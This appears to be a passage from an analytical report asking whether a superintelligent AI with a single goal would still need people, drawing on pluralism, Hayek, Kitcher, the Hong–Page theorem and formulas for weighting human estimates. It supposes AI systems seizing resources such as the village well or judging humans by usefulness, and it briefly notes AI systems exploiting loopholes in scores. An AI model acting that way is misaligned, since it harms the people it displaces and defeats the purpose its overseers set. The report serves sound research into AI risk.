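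A commenter in *Wanted*, a forum thread collecting arguments for why AIs would need humans, said that storing detailed scans of much of humanity seems to require few resources by the standards of the solar system. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that keeps such a record and sells a copy to aliens, who run digital humans for their own purposes. They call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on after superintelligence, though they do not consider it a happy one. A record would not contain answers to questions that nobody thought to record. The AI could get those answers from a simulation, but without living people it would have no independent way to check them.

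Scans and digital advisers would be useless as a fallback after a disaster that destroyed all the computers, however varied the advisers were. The AI would instead need something that could survive the disaster and act in the physical world, such as shielded robots or living creatures bred for the work. Neither is available yet. One estimate in the Asterisk interview was that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype of a fully capable humanoid robot to the hundreds of millions needed to replace human workers. A fallback could need far fewer robots, so an AI might have one well before it could do without human labour generally.

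A commenter in *Wanted* who had interviewed the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge reported a more ambitious version of the backup idea. Vinge reportedly said that if all the machines disappeared, people would build up to superintelligence again because that is in their nature. But the new superintelligence might have different goals. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi would benefit from this kind of backup only if people restored it or built another AI with the same goal.

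## The view that civilisation is not a single optimisation problem

Both positions so far compare people with other uses of the same land and energy, which requires scoring the alternatives on one scale. A third group of writers, from AI research, cybernetics and economics, doubts that a civilisation has such a scale. Most of them were not asking whether an AI would keep people. Their arguments rest on different grounds, so if one failed, the others could still hold.

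### Disagreement that does not go away

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) use the term *Axiom of Rational Convergence* for the assumption that, under ideal conditions, rational agents end up with the same beliefs and values. Suppose a village has to share one well in a dry summer. One family wants equal shares, another thinks a household with a sick child should get more, a third wants to reward whoever dug the well, and the oldest family expects to draw first. Under this assumption, the families would all agree if they had unlimited time, full information and no biases.

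Leibo and colleagues find the axiom of convergence in much writing on AI safety. Their main example is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of *coherent extrapolated volition*, which says an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. The proposal treats present disagreements largely as errors that better thinking would remove. They compare the axiom to Euclid's postulate about parallel lines. Geometers can replace that postulate and get a consistent geometry of a curved surface, and AI theorists could give up convergence and still have a consistent account of safety.

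The paper's own account treats lasting disagreement as normal and asks how people who disagree can live together. They do so mostly through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, and they need not like the results. Someone may obey a ruling because she accepts the procedure, because she fears the police or because everyone has always obeyed. For AI, the paper recommends that systems know the setting they are working in, that communities shape the norms of the systems they use, that systems go on learning from approval and disapproval, and that many overlapping bodies share authority over them. The paper denies that this is relativism, because although norms differ from place to place, researchers can still study which methods of settling disputes stop those disputes from spreading.

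Their evidence is that some disagreements persist however much education, information and time people have. This is reasonable evidence about people, but it may not apply to ideal reasoners, whom nobody has observed. Leibo and colleagues also don't assume that reasoners would converge on questions of fact, which is harder to accept. Engineers from very different cultures agree about which beam will hold up a roof, because the beam either breaks or it doesn't. Leibo and colleagues do accept that better information could settle some disputes.

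A more serious limitation is that reasoners who never converge can each still have a single goal, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows. Nobody could argue an AI that wants only digits of pi into caring about the village, and if the AI were strong enough to take the well, it would have no need to compromise. Leibo and colleagues think the basic risk is that one system or coalition gains overwhelming power, and they look to institutions to prevent it. So their argument applies to a world in which no party can impose its will on the rest, but it does not show that the world will stay that way.

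The variety they recommend among AI systems could also be shallow. They argue that a single system serving everyone has to be bland, since a joke that suits a comedy writer's assistant would be out of place in technical support. But they accept that developers could adapt one general model for both jobs.

### Goals that nobody can compute

Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that anyone could write down a complete objective function. He follows the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who saw reaching a goal as keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. For example, a gardener who opens a greenhouse window to lower the temperature also lets out moisture and lets in insects. With more variables, the number of possible outcomes soon exceeds what any physical computer could check.

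Heylighen gives the example of chess, where about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns produce 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Real-world problems are harder because they have no fixed list of moves. An AI trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips might replace its wooden beams with metal because of termites, then replace the metal with concrete because of rust, and then have to deal with concrete rot. Heylighen concludes that such an AI could never remove all the obstacles.

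However, chess is also the best counterexample. No program examines 10⁸⁸ sequences. Strong programs follow promising lines for some distance, estimate how good the resulting positions are and ignore nearly everything else. The search space is so large that they usually cannot prove a move is the best one, but they have one goal and have played better than any human for about twenty years.

Heylighen grants that rules of thumb shorten the search and that more computing power helps in chess. But he argues that such rules depend on the particular problem, and that in matters like politics and the weather, extra reasoning soon brings diminishing returns because reliable information runs out. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would be close to omniscient. People have to act in the same unpredictable world, though, so a paperclip maker could get its way without foreseeing every obstacle,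 as long as it coped with obstacles better than the people who opposed it.

Heylighen's argument about conflicting values bears more directly on diversity. Animals have no single inner measure of success. Hunger, fear, pain and curiosity work partly independently and often conflict. A thirsty deer drinks at a stream until it hears a twig crack, and then fear overrides its thirst. A deer that responded only to thirst would be easy prey. Heylighen thinks such inconsistency makes an agent adaptable, because each concern keeps the others from going to extremes. He therefore expects a superintelligence to need many values and not to replace them with one.

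He may be right that a mind works better this way, but a mind with one final goal could also contain many alarms and rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. Similarly, in Heylighen's account of evolution, thirst and fear are stand-ins for reproductive fitness, which no animal calculates. The variety he defends can also exist within a single mind, so an AI with twenty competing drives would have it even if no other minds existed.

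### Measures that become targets

According to *Goodhart's law*, also known as Campbell's law, even a measure that is easy to compute becomes a worse guide to what people care about the more they use it as a target. Heylighen's examples are teachers who prepare pupils for the test rather than helping them understand the subject, and scientists who publish their work in fragments because employers count papers. AI systems do something similar when they exploit a loophole to get a high score without doing the intended task.

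Some of this loss occurs even when nobody exploits a loophole. Suppose an AI screens thousands of possible antibiotics with a laboratory test. Each score is the drug's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. The top scorers are partly good and partly lucky, so a drug that scores 3 points above average is typically only 1.5 points better than average. If the AI instead scores each drug by the mean of k tests with independent errors, the drug's expected advantage over the average drug is k/(k + 1) times its measured advantage. With four tests, a measured advantage of 3 points typically reflects a true advantage of 2.4.

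An AI with a single goal would therefore benefit from using several measures that go wrong in different ways. It might need people for some of them. If it wanted patients to feel well, for example, it would have to ask them how they felt. But it could use several kinds of instrument, and no people, to test whether a drug kills bacteria.

Goodhart's law also depends on a gap between the measure and what somebody really wants. An AI that really wanted as many paperclips as possible would have no such gap. The gap would be a problem for the people who had asked for paperclips, because they also wanted to stay alive. The law is therefore a good argument against giving a powerful AI one simple goal, but it does not show that an AI with such a goal would fail to achieve it.

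### Knowledge that no centre has

Hayek (1945) argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* on the grounds that no planner ever has all the relevant knowledge. A body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places. A shipper may know which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses are currently available. Statistics leave out such facts because they lump together things that differ in location and quality. Hayek concluded that decisions have to be left to "the man on the spot".

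That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If a source of tin disappears, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin without having to learn why. Hayek added that even a single mind controlling a small economy would have to give each scarce resource a number like a price and adjust those numbers one at a time, because it could not recalculate everything after each small change.

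In a 1968 lecture, published in English in 2002 as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek went further and described competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. Another English version of the lecture compares competition to sports and examinations, which would be pointless if everyone already knew who would do best. Suppose three bakeries open on one street and two close within a year. The two failures help show which bread the residents prefer, which nobody knew beforehand. If someone had known, the money spent on those two bakeries would have been pure waste.

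Advances in AI may weaken the argument about local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI can record know-how that was once only in workers' heads, and can process much more information in one place. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less independence for local managers. They find early evidence largely consistent with this, although some conditions could still favour decentralisation. The economist Daron Acemoglu notes in *Would AI-enabled communism work*, a 2023 column in Khaleej Times, that by Hayek's reasoning even an all-powerful language model could not deal with dispersed knowledge. But he points out that the companies leading AI development are in the business of centralising information.

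Hayek conceded that it was "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the market's solution. An AI civilisation would not need such a mind, because it could leave decisions to millions of local AI systems that traded with one another at market prices. A camera in the steamer's hold would detect the empty space, and a program could sell it. Decisions would still be decentralised, as Hayek recommended, but a machine would replace his man on the spot. The bakery experiment differs because it would still need people to eat the bread, even if machines ran all three bakeries.

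### Intelligence as the product of a society

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the picture of a single machine that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising many minds. Language allowed each generation to build on what the last had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people over periods longer than a working life. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a different part of the work and combine the results.

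The history is suggestive, but our ancestors had to cooperate to solve bigger problems because they couldn't enlarge a person's brain a thousandfold or copy one person's memories into another. AI developers can build societies of agents, but they can also build larger models. The historical pattern is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it would be about another species with our limits.

Evans and colleagues also cite their finding that reasoning models rewarded only for correct answers during training began to produce something like a debate between several points of view. If that finding is right, it is evidence that varied perspectives help with reasoning. It is poor evidence that variety conflicts with a single objective, because training for one objective produced the variety within a single model.

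### How a planner with one goal would divide the work

The philosopher Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, worked out when someone with only one goal would want people to pursue different ideas. He imagined chemists looking for the structure of an important molecule, either by using X-ray photographs or by guessing and building models. They all agree that X-rays give each chemist the better chance, so, being rational, they all choose X-rays. But in this case only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure. A ruler who controlled the whole workforce and wanted only the answer would have assigned some chemists to the less promising method.

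Suppose that ten researchers face two hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. The favourite has a probability of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4. If n researchers work on the true hypothesis, they establish it with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and work on the false one achieves nothing. With six researchers on the favourite and four on the alternative, the chance of success is

0.6 × (1 − 0.8⁶) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.679.

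With all ten on the favourite it is 0.6 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.536. The table gives the results for other divisions.

| Researchers on the favourite | Researchers on the alternative | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.536 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.599 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.643 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.669 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.672 |

Dividing the group helps because each extra researcher on a hypothesis adds less than the one before. A tenth researcher on the favourite raises the overall chance of success by about 0.016, whereas the same person working alone on the alternative would raise it by 0.08, even though the alternative is less likely to be true.

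Kitcher gives a general formula for this case. Let p₁ and p₂ be the prospects of the two approaches, N the number of researchers, and k a measure of how quickly extra effort pays off, so that n people on approach i succeed with probability pᵢ(1 − e^(−kn)). The best number to put on the favourite is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

In the example, e^(−k) is 0.8, so k is about 0.223 and n is about 5.9, which rounds to six. A planner with ten researchers should put at least one on the alternative unless the favourite's probability is above about 88%.

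Kitcher also showed that selfish researchers can come close to the best division without a planner. Suppose each of the ten wants only to win a prize, and everyone on the successful line has an equal chance of winning it. If all ten work on the favourite, each has about a 5.4% chance of winning. Anyone who moves alone to the alternative has an 8% chance, so somebody moves. Two more then gain by following. With seven on the favourite and three on the alternative, nobody gains by switching. The group then has a 66.9% chance of success, only slightly below the best possible.

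Dividing researchers among several methods is not always best, because some methods achieve little until enough people work on them together. In Kitcher's model of such methods, the planner should assign everyone to the better method if there are no more researchers than one method needs to reach its full potential. But where extra effort brings diminishing returns from the start, an AI with one goal could have a strong reason to pursue several approaches. A civilisation that supports many lines of research may therefore still be solving a single optimisation problem.

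The model is not a reason to employ different kinds of researcher, however, because all ten are interchangeable. Ten copies of one program would achieve the same 0.679 if six were told to work on the favourite and four on the alternative. People may need ambition or stubbornness to keep working on an unpopular idea. Kitcher mentions the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept defending continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s when the physics seemed to rule it out. A program could work on a theory it rated improbable simply because it was told to.

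The calculation also assumes that somebody has already thought of the true hypothesis. If nobody has, the chance of success is zero no matter how the planner divides the group. The planner then faces Schelling's problem, because it cannot list the ideas that would never occur to it.

### From many minds to human minds

An AI civilisation could have conflicting values, several measures of success, local decision-makers and competing research teams without any people in it. The arguments so far support plurality, but without a further premise they don't show that any of the minds should be human. Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in their future society to be non-biological, and they argue that institutions depend more on roles than on who fills them. A court works because it has a judge, attorneys and a jury, whoever they are, so by that reasoning it could also work if all of them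 were machines.

Evans and colleagues nevertheless write that "humans remain in the loop", because no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself, so different institutions have to check one another. This is a good argument for independent auditors, but one of their examples suggests that the auditor could be an AI: a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring algorithm. A human auditor might be better if AI systems tended to overlook the same problems, or if the audit were meant to protect people whose interests the AI systems did not share. Evans and colleagues do not develop either point.

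Heylighen argues that AI would need people because useful data come from acting in the world with a body, needs and a sense of what matters, and no independent AI could gather such data alone. He expects people and AI to form a *Global Brain*, a worldwide network in which each compensates for the other's limitations. He answers the objection that robots could provide the bodies by saying that a robot is made of hard, inert material and has nothing like an animal's constant need to keep itself alive. That difference might explain why a robot would not feel pain, but not why it could not measure the acidity of a lake or notice that a bridge had cracked.

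Heylighen's argument is stronger on where goals come from. He thinks language models have no aims of their own and only pursue those that users give them. If all AI were like this, a civilisation without people would have nobody to decide what was worth doing. But an AI can keep pursuing a goal after the person who set it has died, as a trust can keep paying for a garden after its founder's death. Heylighen also allows that people may one day build artificial systems with drives of their own.

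Hayek similarly describes the economic problem as using resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". A resident may not know how much she would pay for a quieter street until she has to choose between two flats. An AI could predict her choice from her past behaviour, but the prediction would be right only if it matched what she wanted, and she might change her mind. People are therefore indispensable to an AI whose goal is to give them what they want, but to an AI without that goal, her preference matters only if she has something it needs or can get in its way.

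For Leibo and colleagues, the communities that have to live together are human from the start. People have claims on one another and control the institutions that AI systems are now joining. This gives people a good deal of influence over how those institutions develop, but it does not guarantee them a permanent place. Horses were part of city transport long before cars and lorries, but very few remain, even though city transport is still varied.

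A defender of this third view could answer that the comparison with horses repeats the original mistake. If people's ends matter in their own right, the families in the village do not have to prove they are useful to whoever controls the well. This would explain why the question of usefulness seems wrongly framed to some people, and it is a good reason not to build an AI that would decide the families' future by how useful they were to it. But the argument appeals to intrinsic value, which an AI with other goals could ignore.

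## When a weaker but different thinker improves a group

Even a superintelligence could gain from a person's help if the two made different mistakes. There are mathematical results on when this happens, both for groups that search for a solution and for groups that combine estimates.

### The Hong–Page theorem

The best-known result is from Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They claimed that a team picked at random from a large pool of capable problem solvers does better than a team of the best individuals. They argued that the best individuals in a large pool resemble one another, and that the team loses more from this similarity than it gains from their ability.

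In the theorem, a problem is a finite set of possible solutions, and V(x) is the value of solution x. A problem solver φ can start from any solution x and stops at a solution φ(x), which may be the same one. Hong and Page made the following assumptions:

1. Everyone agrees on the value of each solution, and exactly one solution has the highest value.
2. Nobody ever makes a solution worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x). Solvers who start again from their own stopping point stay there, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
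3. Every solver, working alone, misses the best solution from at least one starting point.
4. For every solution except the best, at least one solver moves away from it.
5. One solver has a higher average result than any other.
6. Members of a group take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody moves.

Suppose someone draws solvers at random, with repeats allowed. According to the theorem, there are almost certainly numbers N₁ and N for which N₁ random solvers do better together than the N₁ best from a separate draw of N.

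A small example from Romaniega (2023), *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, illustrates this. It has four solutions, a, b, c and d, and three solvers, here called Ann, Ben and Cat. The table shows where each solver stops.

| Start | Value of start | Ann stops at | Ben stops at | Cat stops at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
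| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Ann is the best solver, averaging 0.75, while Ben and Cat both average about 0.69. If Ann starts from a, she gets stuck at b, but Ben can move from b to c, and Ann can then move from c to d. Together, Ann and Ben always find the best solution. Cat is exactly as able as Ben, but she can't help Ann because she gets stuck at b too.

### How the simulated agents search

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues regard it as the main support for Hong and Page's claim. In the version that Grim and colleagues repeated, 2,000 points form a ring. Each point is a possible answer, and its height, a random whole number from 1 to 100, shows how good that answer is.

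Each agent has three different step lengths between 1 and 12, in a fixed order, which makes 1,320 possible agents. Suppose an agent with steps of 3, 7 and 12 starts at point 112. It checks point 115 and moves there if that point is higher. It then checks 7 steps ahead of its current position, then 12, then 3 again, moving whenever it finds a higher point and stopping when none of the three steps leads to one. Its score is the average height it reaches from all 2,000 starting points. In a group, the first agent searches until it is stuck, the next continues from there, and they keep taking turns until none of them can find a higher point.

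Grim and colleagues compared groups of nine random agents with groups of the nine highest scorers on 1,000 different rings. The random groups reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for the highest scorers, and did better 97.6% of the time.

The best agents did worse because they had nearly the same step lengths. On one ring, all nine used 4 and 12, and together they had only five of the twelve step lengths, while nine random agents would have about eleven. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* separates two causes of the result: diverse groups explore in more directions, and experts at the same task tend to search in similar ways.

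### The dispute over the theorem

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was false as Hong and Page had stated it and trivial once corrected. The theorem is true if no two solutions have equal value, but it can fail if two do. Suppose b and c are equally good, one solver moves from b to c, and another moves from c to b. Somebody always moves, as the fourth assumption requires, but the group may never reach d.

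To show that the corrected theorem is trivial, Thompson imagined a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die fifty times gives a random group that almost certainly includes all six. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the fifty best solvers almost certainly gives fifty copies of the same one. The theorem assumes that fifty copies do no better than one, that any single solver sometimes fails, and that all six together always succeed. The random group therefore wins because it contains the best solver and the other five.

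She also argued that the theorem does not explain the simulation, because the simulated agents break its fourth assumption. An agent that reaches the second-highest point on the ring can leave it only if the highest point is a few steps ahead, so usually every agent gets stuck there. She thought the random groups did well because randomness often improves algorithms, which computer scientists had known for decades. The groups she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random group.

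Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's mathematical criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant", although he thought her point about randomness was valuable. He compared the problem of equal values to that of a shopper who likes apples and oranges equally but can still choose, and he proposed a simple rule for breaking ties. Romaniega replied that such a rule would choose between b and c, but the problem is that nobody can get from either of them to d. Assuming that somebody can always *improve* on any solution except the best would repair the theorem, but it would also make it unsurprising that the whole group gets to the best solution.

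*Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (Singer 2019) argues that diversity explains the simulation's results and that the disagreement came partly from unclear measures of diversity. Hong and Page's measure compares steps position by position, so an agent with steps of 1, 2 and 3 counts as completely different from one with 3, 1 and 2, although both use the same steps. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different step lengths as possible. These groups, selected without any randomness, did significantly better than random ones. This is good evidence against Thompson's explanation of the simulation, but it does not answer the charge that the theorem is trivial.

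### When the best agents win

Grim and colleagues also asked whether the best agents in the simulation were experts, and suggested that "luckiest" might describe them better than "best". An expert on the fuel economy of this year's cars should also be good at judging next year's. In the simulation, however, every height is random, so an agent that does well on one ring is no more likely than any other to do well on the next.

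They therefore made the rings smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights. They gave random heights to only some of the points (one in five on average, for example) and joined these points with straight slopes. On smooth rings, an agent's success did carry over from one ring to the next. A step of 1 was nearly always useful because an agent could use it to climb any slope to the top, and a step of 12 was useful for crossing valleys.

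Once the random heights were more than about four points apart, the best agents beat the random groups by a small margin. With an average gap of six, for example, the best agents scored 0.760 and the random groups scored 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The random groups regained their lead when Grim and colleagues let agents take longer steps (up to 24 for an average gap of eight). Random groups also did better if all the agents searched from the same point at once and then continued from the best point any of them had found. In many respects, groups that mixed random agents with the best ones did better than either kind alone. This is encouraging for the idea of adding people to a group of AI systems, but the best agents in these simulations were only slightly better than the rest.

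Romaniega proved a theorem with the opposite conclusion, that ability beats diversity. In his model, one member of the diverse group makes one solution worse, and the group stops if one member undoes another's change. The able group always finds the best solution, while the diverse group sometimes stops before reaching it. The case for diversity therefore depends heavily on the assumption that no member makes a solution worse. But Romaniega assumed that whenever most of the able group is stuck, exactly one member can still make progress, so his able group needs some diversity too.

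Researchers still disagree about how much the model can show. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does. Landemore and Sakai (2024) reviewed the results in *Revisiting Plato's Cave* and found that they generally support including more people in political deliberation, but support bringing back experts in some contexts. Barrett (2025) argues in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* that critics are wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies.

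### What survives

The best individuals do not always make the best group. As the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson notes, a coach picking a relay team should choose the fastest runners, and Hong and Page's results show that not every task is like a relay race. A weaker member can help if she can make progress where the stronger ones are stuck and the group can recognise that progress. Ben and Cat are equally able, but only Ben meets the first condition.

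The theorem's use of copies is more realistic for AI than for people, because a developer can run fifty copies of a program. However, copies of a capable AI might achieve more together than one would alone. Romaniega points out that a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao could divide the work on a hard problem, or one copy could continue where another had stopped. Kitcher's ten interchangeable researchers also gained from dividing their effort.

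The third assumption matters more for a superintelligence. Thompson observed that the best way to solve the simulated problem is to check all 2,000 points, and an agent that did so would need no help. A superintelligence could do this for small problems, but it could not check every possible drug or proof. It might therefore still get stuck, though not necessarily where a person could make progress.

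If the AI did get stuck, a person's poor average would matter little, provided that the AI could check suggestions quickly. Suppose an AI solves 90 of 100 puzzles and a person solves five. Together they solve 95 if her five are among the ten that the AI failed to solve, but she adds nothing if the AI had solved them too. When she is wrong, the AI loses only the time it takes to reject her answer.

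### Crowds and average error

Groups often have to act before anyone can check their answer. A town deciding how high to build a flood wall, for example, needs an estimate now and will learn only later whether it was right. In such cases a weaker thinker can make the group's estimate worse, but their errors can also cancel out other members' errors. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier research had found that diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for hard technical or mathematical problems.

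There is an exact formula for the error of an average. Suppose n people make guesses s₁, s₂, …, sₙ about a quantity whose true value is θ, and let c be the mean of their guesses. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(sᵢ − c)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. This follows from writing sᵢ − θ as (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ), squaring it and averaging over everyone. The cross term disappears because the differences from the mean, sᵢ − c, add up to zero.

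Suppose a town has 100 empty houses, and an AI guesses 99 while a resident guesses 107. Their mean is 103, so its squared error is 9. The individual squared errors are 1 and 49, which average 25, and subtracting the variance of the guesses, 16, gives the same 9. The mean does better than the average member of the pair but much worse than the AI. The formula guarantees only that a crowd does at least as well as its average member.

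More variety does not necessarily make a crowd more accurate, either. If the resident guesses 119 instead, the variance of the guesses rises from 16 to 100, but the squared error of the mean also rises, from 9 to 81. Romaniega criticises a lecture in which Page reasoned that a crowd must be like-minded to be badly wrong, but acknowledges that Page was more careful elsewhere. In a later book, Page warned that choosing the three most varied students makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate.

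### How much weight to give the weaker guess

The AI does not have to count the resident's guess equally with its own. Suppose the two of them estimate many quantities, and that both are *unbiased*, meaning that their errors average out to zero. The AI's errors have variance a² and the human's have variance h². Let ρ be the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if their errors always rise and fall together in proportion, and 0 if there is no such tendency. If the AI gives the human's estimate weight w and its own weight 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

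(1 − w)²a² + w²h² + 2w(1 − w)ρah.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = (a² − ρah) / (a² + h² − 2ρah).

With that weight, the remaining error variance is

a²h²(1 − ρ²) / (a² + h² − 2ρah).

Suppose the AI's error variance is 1 and the human's is 9, so the human's typical error is three times as large. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weighted average of their estimates gives the human's a weight of 1/10 and has an error variance of 0.9, a tenth lower than the AI's alone.

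But the human's estimate helps only if the AI gives it a small enough weight. If their errors are uncorrelated, any weight above 0.2 is worse than ignoring her. Equal weights would raise the error variance to 2.5.

Now suppose the AI consults a second AI instead. The second AI also has an error variance of 1, but the two AIs' errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best mixture weights them equally and has an error variance of (1 + 0.8)/2, which is also 0.9. So the second AI is exactly as useful as the human, even though her error variance is nine times as large. The human would be more useful if the correlation were 0.9, and the second AI would be more useful if it were 0.5.

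Adding more AIs of the same kind soon helps very little. If each has an error variance of 1 and every pair's errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average of n AIs has an error variance of 0.8 + 0.2/n. This stays above 0.8 however many there are, because their shared errors do not cancel. Adding one human whose errors were uncorrelated with theirs could bring the variance down to about 0.73.

Differences between people matter for the same reason. Suppose the first AI consults ten people, each with an error variance of 9 and errors uncorrelated with its own. If all ten always give the same answer, the best mixture has a variance of 0.9, just as it would with one person. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5, the variance is about 0.83. If their errors are uncorrelated with one another, it is about 0.47.

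The different thinker in these formulas need not be human. A program with the same error variance and the same correlations would be just as useful, and one that matched the first AI's accuracy but had uncorrelated errors would cut the variance to 0.5. The substitution argument raises the question of whether an AI could build such a program. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but researchers can measure how strongly the errors of existing models are correlated.

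### Zero and negative weights

The table shows how the best weight on the human changes with the correlation, if the AI's error variance is still 1 and the human's is 9.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the human | Remaining error variance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | −0.125 | 0.90 |

At a correlation of 1/3, the AI should ignore the human's estimate. In general, this happens when the correlation equals the AI's typical error divided by the human's (ρ = a/h), so the threshold falls as the gap in ability grows. If the human's typical error were ten times the AI's, the threshold would be 0.1.

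Above that point the best weight is negative, so the AI should move its estimate away from the human's. Suppose both value houses from photographs, and flattering photographs mislead the AI a little and the human a lot. If the AI values a house at £100,000 and the human at £108,000, the photographs were probably flattering, so the AI's figure is probably too high as well. With a weight of −0.125, the AI should lower its estimate to £99,000.

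The human's estimate is therefore useful again, because it indicates an error that the AI shares. At a correlation of 0.6, using her estimate reduces the error variance to 0.9, the same as when the errors are uncorrelated. But the AI has to know the correlation fairly well. If it assumed 0.6 and the true figure was 0, a weight of −0.125 would raise the error variance to about 1.41, and the AI would do better to ignore her estimate.

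### When the AI can predict the answer

A person's answer is also no use to an AI that can already predict it with certainty. Suppose a pupil adds fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms, and a tutoring program has identified this method. The program can predict that she will answer 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3, so her answer gives it no new information.

More formally, let D be everything the AI knows and H the human's answer. If H follows from D, then

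P(θ | D, H) = P(θ | D),

so the AI's beliefs about the true value θ should be the same whether or not it hears the answer.

This also explains the correlation of 1/3. Suppose the AI makes the best possible use of what it knows, so its remaining error comes entirely from facts it lacks. If it can predict the human's answer, that answer gives no information about those facts. Her error is then the AI's error plus an unrelated mistake of her own. If the AI's error has variance 1 and her own mistake has variance 8, her total error has variance 9. The covariance between her error and the AI's is 1, so the correlation is 1/(1 × 3) = 1/3, the value at which her best weight is zero.

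The AI will usually be able to predict a person's answer only in part. It can then learn only from how her answer differs from its prediction, and only if that difference correlates with the truth. Someone who answers by rolling a die is unpredictable, but the AI can't learn anything about the question from her answers. The resident who remembered her grandmother's story about the flood was useful because what she said was true and the AI could not have predicted it.

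A person could also be worth asking even if an AI can predict nearly everything she says. If it correctly predicts 99 of an engineer's 100 comments on its bridge designs, the one it misses might prevent a collapse. The AI may have to listen to all 100, because it doesn't know in advance which one it will get wrong. Asking her might also take fewer resources than predicting her answer, if the prediction requires a long simulation of her.

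So a large gap in ability limits how much an AI could gain from human thought, but doesn't by itself determine whether it would gain anything. If the AI's error variance fell from 1 to 0.01 while the human's stayed at 9, her uncorrelated estimate would reduce the AI's error variance by only about 0.1%, and the AI might not think it worth asking her. But even if she were almost as good as the AI, it would gain nothing if their errors had a correlation of a/h, or if it could predict her answers. Whether people could help depends first on how closely their errors correlate with the AI's and how much of what they would say the AI already knows.

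## Whether slow, stubborn and biased thinking helps discovery

A person's mistakes can change what a group investigates next, though so far this report has treated them only as errors to average out or ignore. A chemist who refuses to give up on an unpromising drug, for example, will keep collecting data about it, and those data may show that her colleagues were wrong. Several habits that look wasteful seem to help discovery in this way, but it is less clear that a machine would need people to supply them.

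### Doctors who share too much

*The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes four imaginary medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one. They already know how well the old one works, so they can learn only from trials of the new one. The researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses whichever treatment seems better to them, so only the last two try the new one.

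Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both of these researchers get disappointing results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance of both occurring here is therefore 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. By Bayes' rule, each disappointing result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If all four researchers hear both results, everybody's odds fall to four-ninths of what they were. The probability that the most optimistic researcher gives to the new treatment being better drops from 0.66 to 0.46. She is now below one half, like the others, so nobody tries the new treatment again or finds out that it was better. If she had heard only her own result, she would have ended at about 0.56 and continued testing.

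Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model from two economists, Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It works as follows:

1. The old treatment succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. The researchers know only that the new treatment's rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better.
3. In each round, every researcher gives 1,000 patients the treatment that he or she currently prefers.
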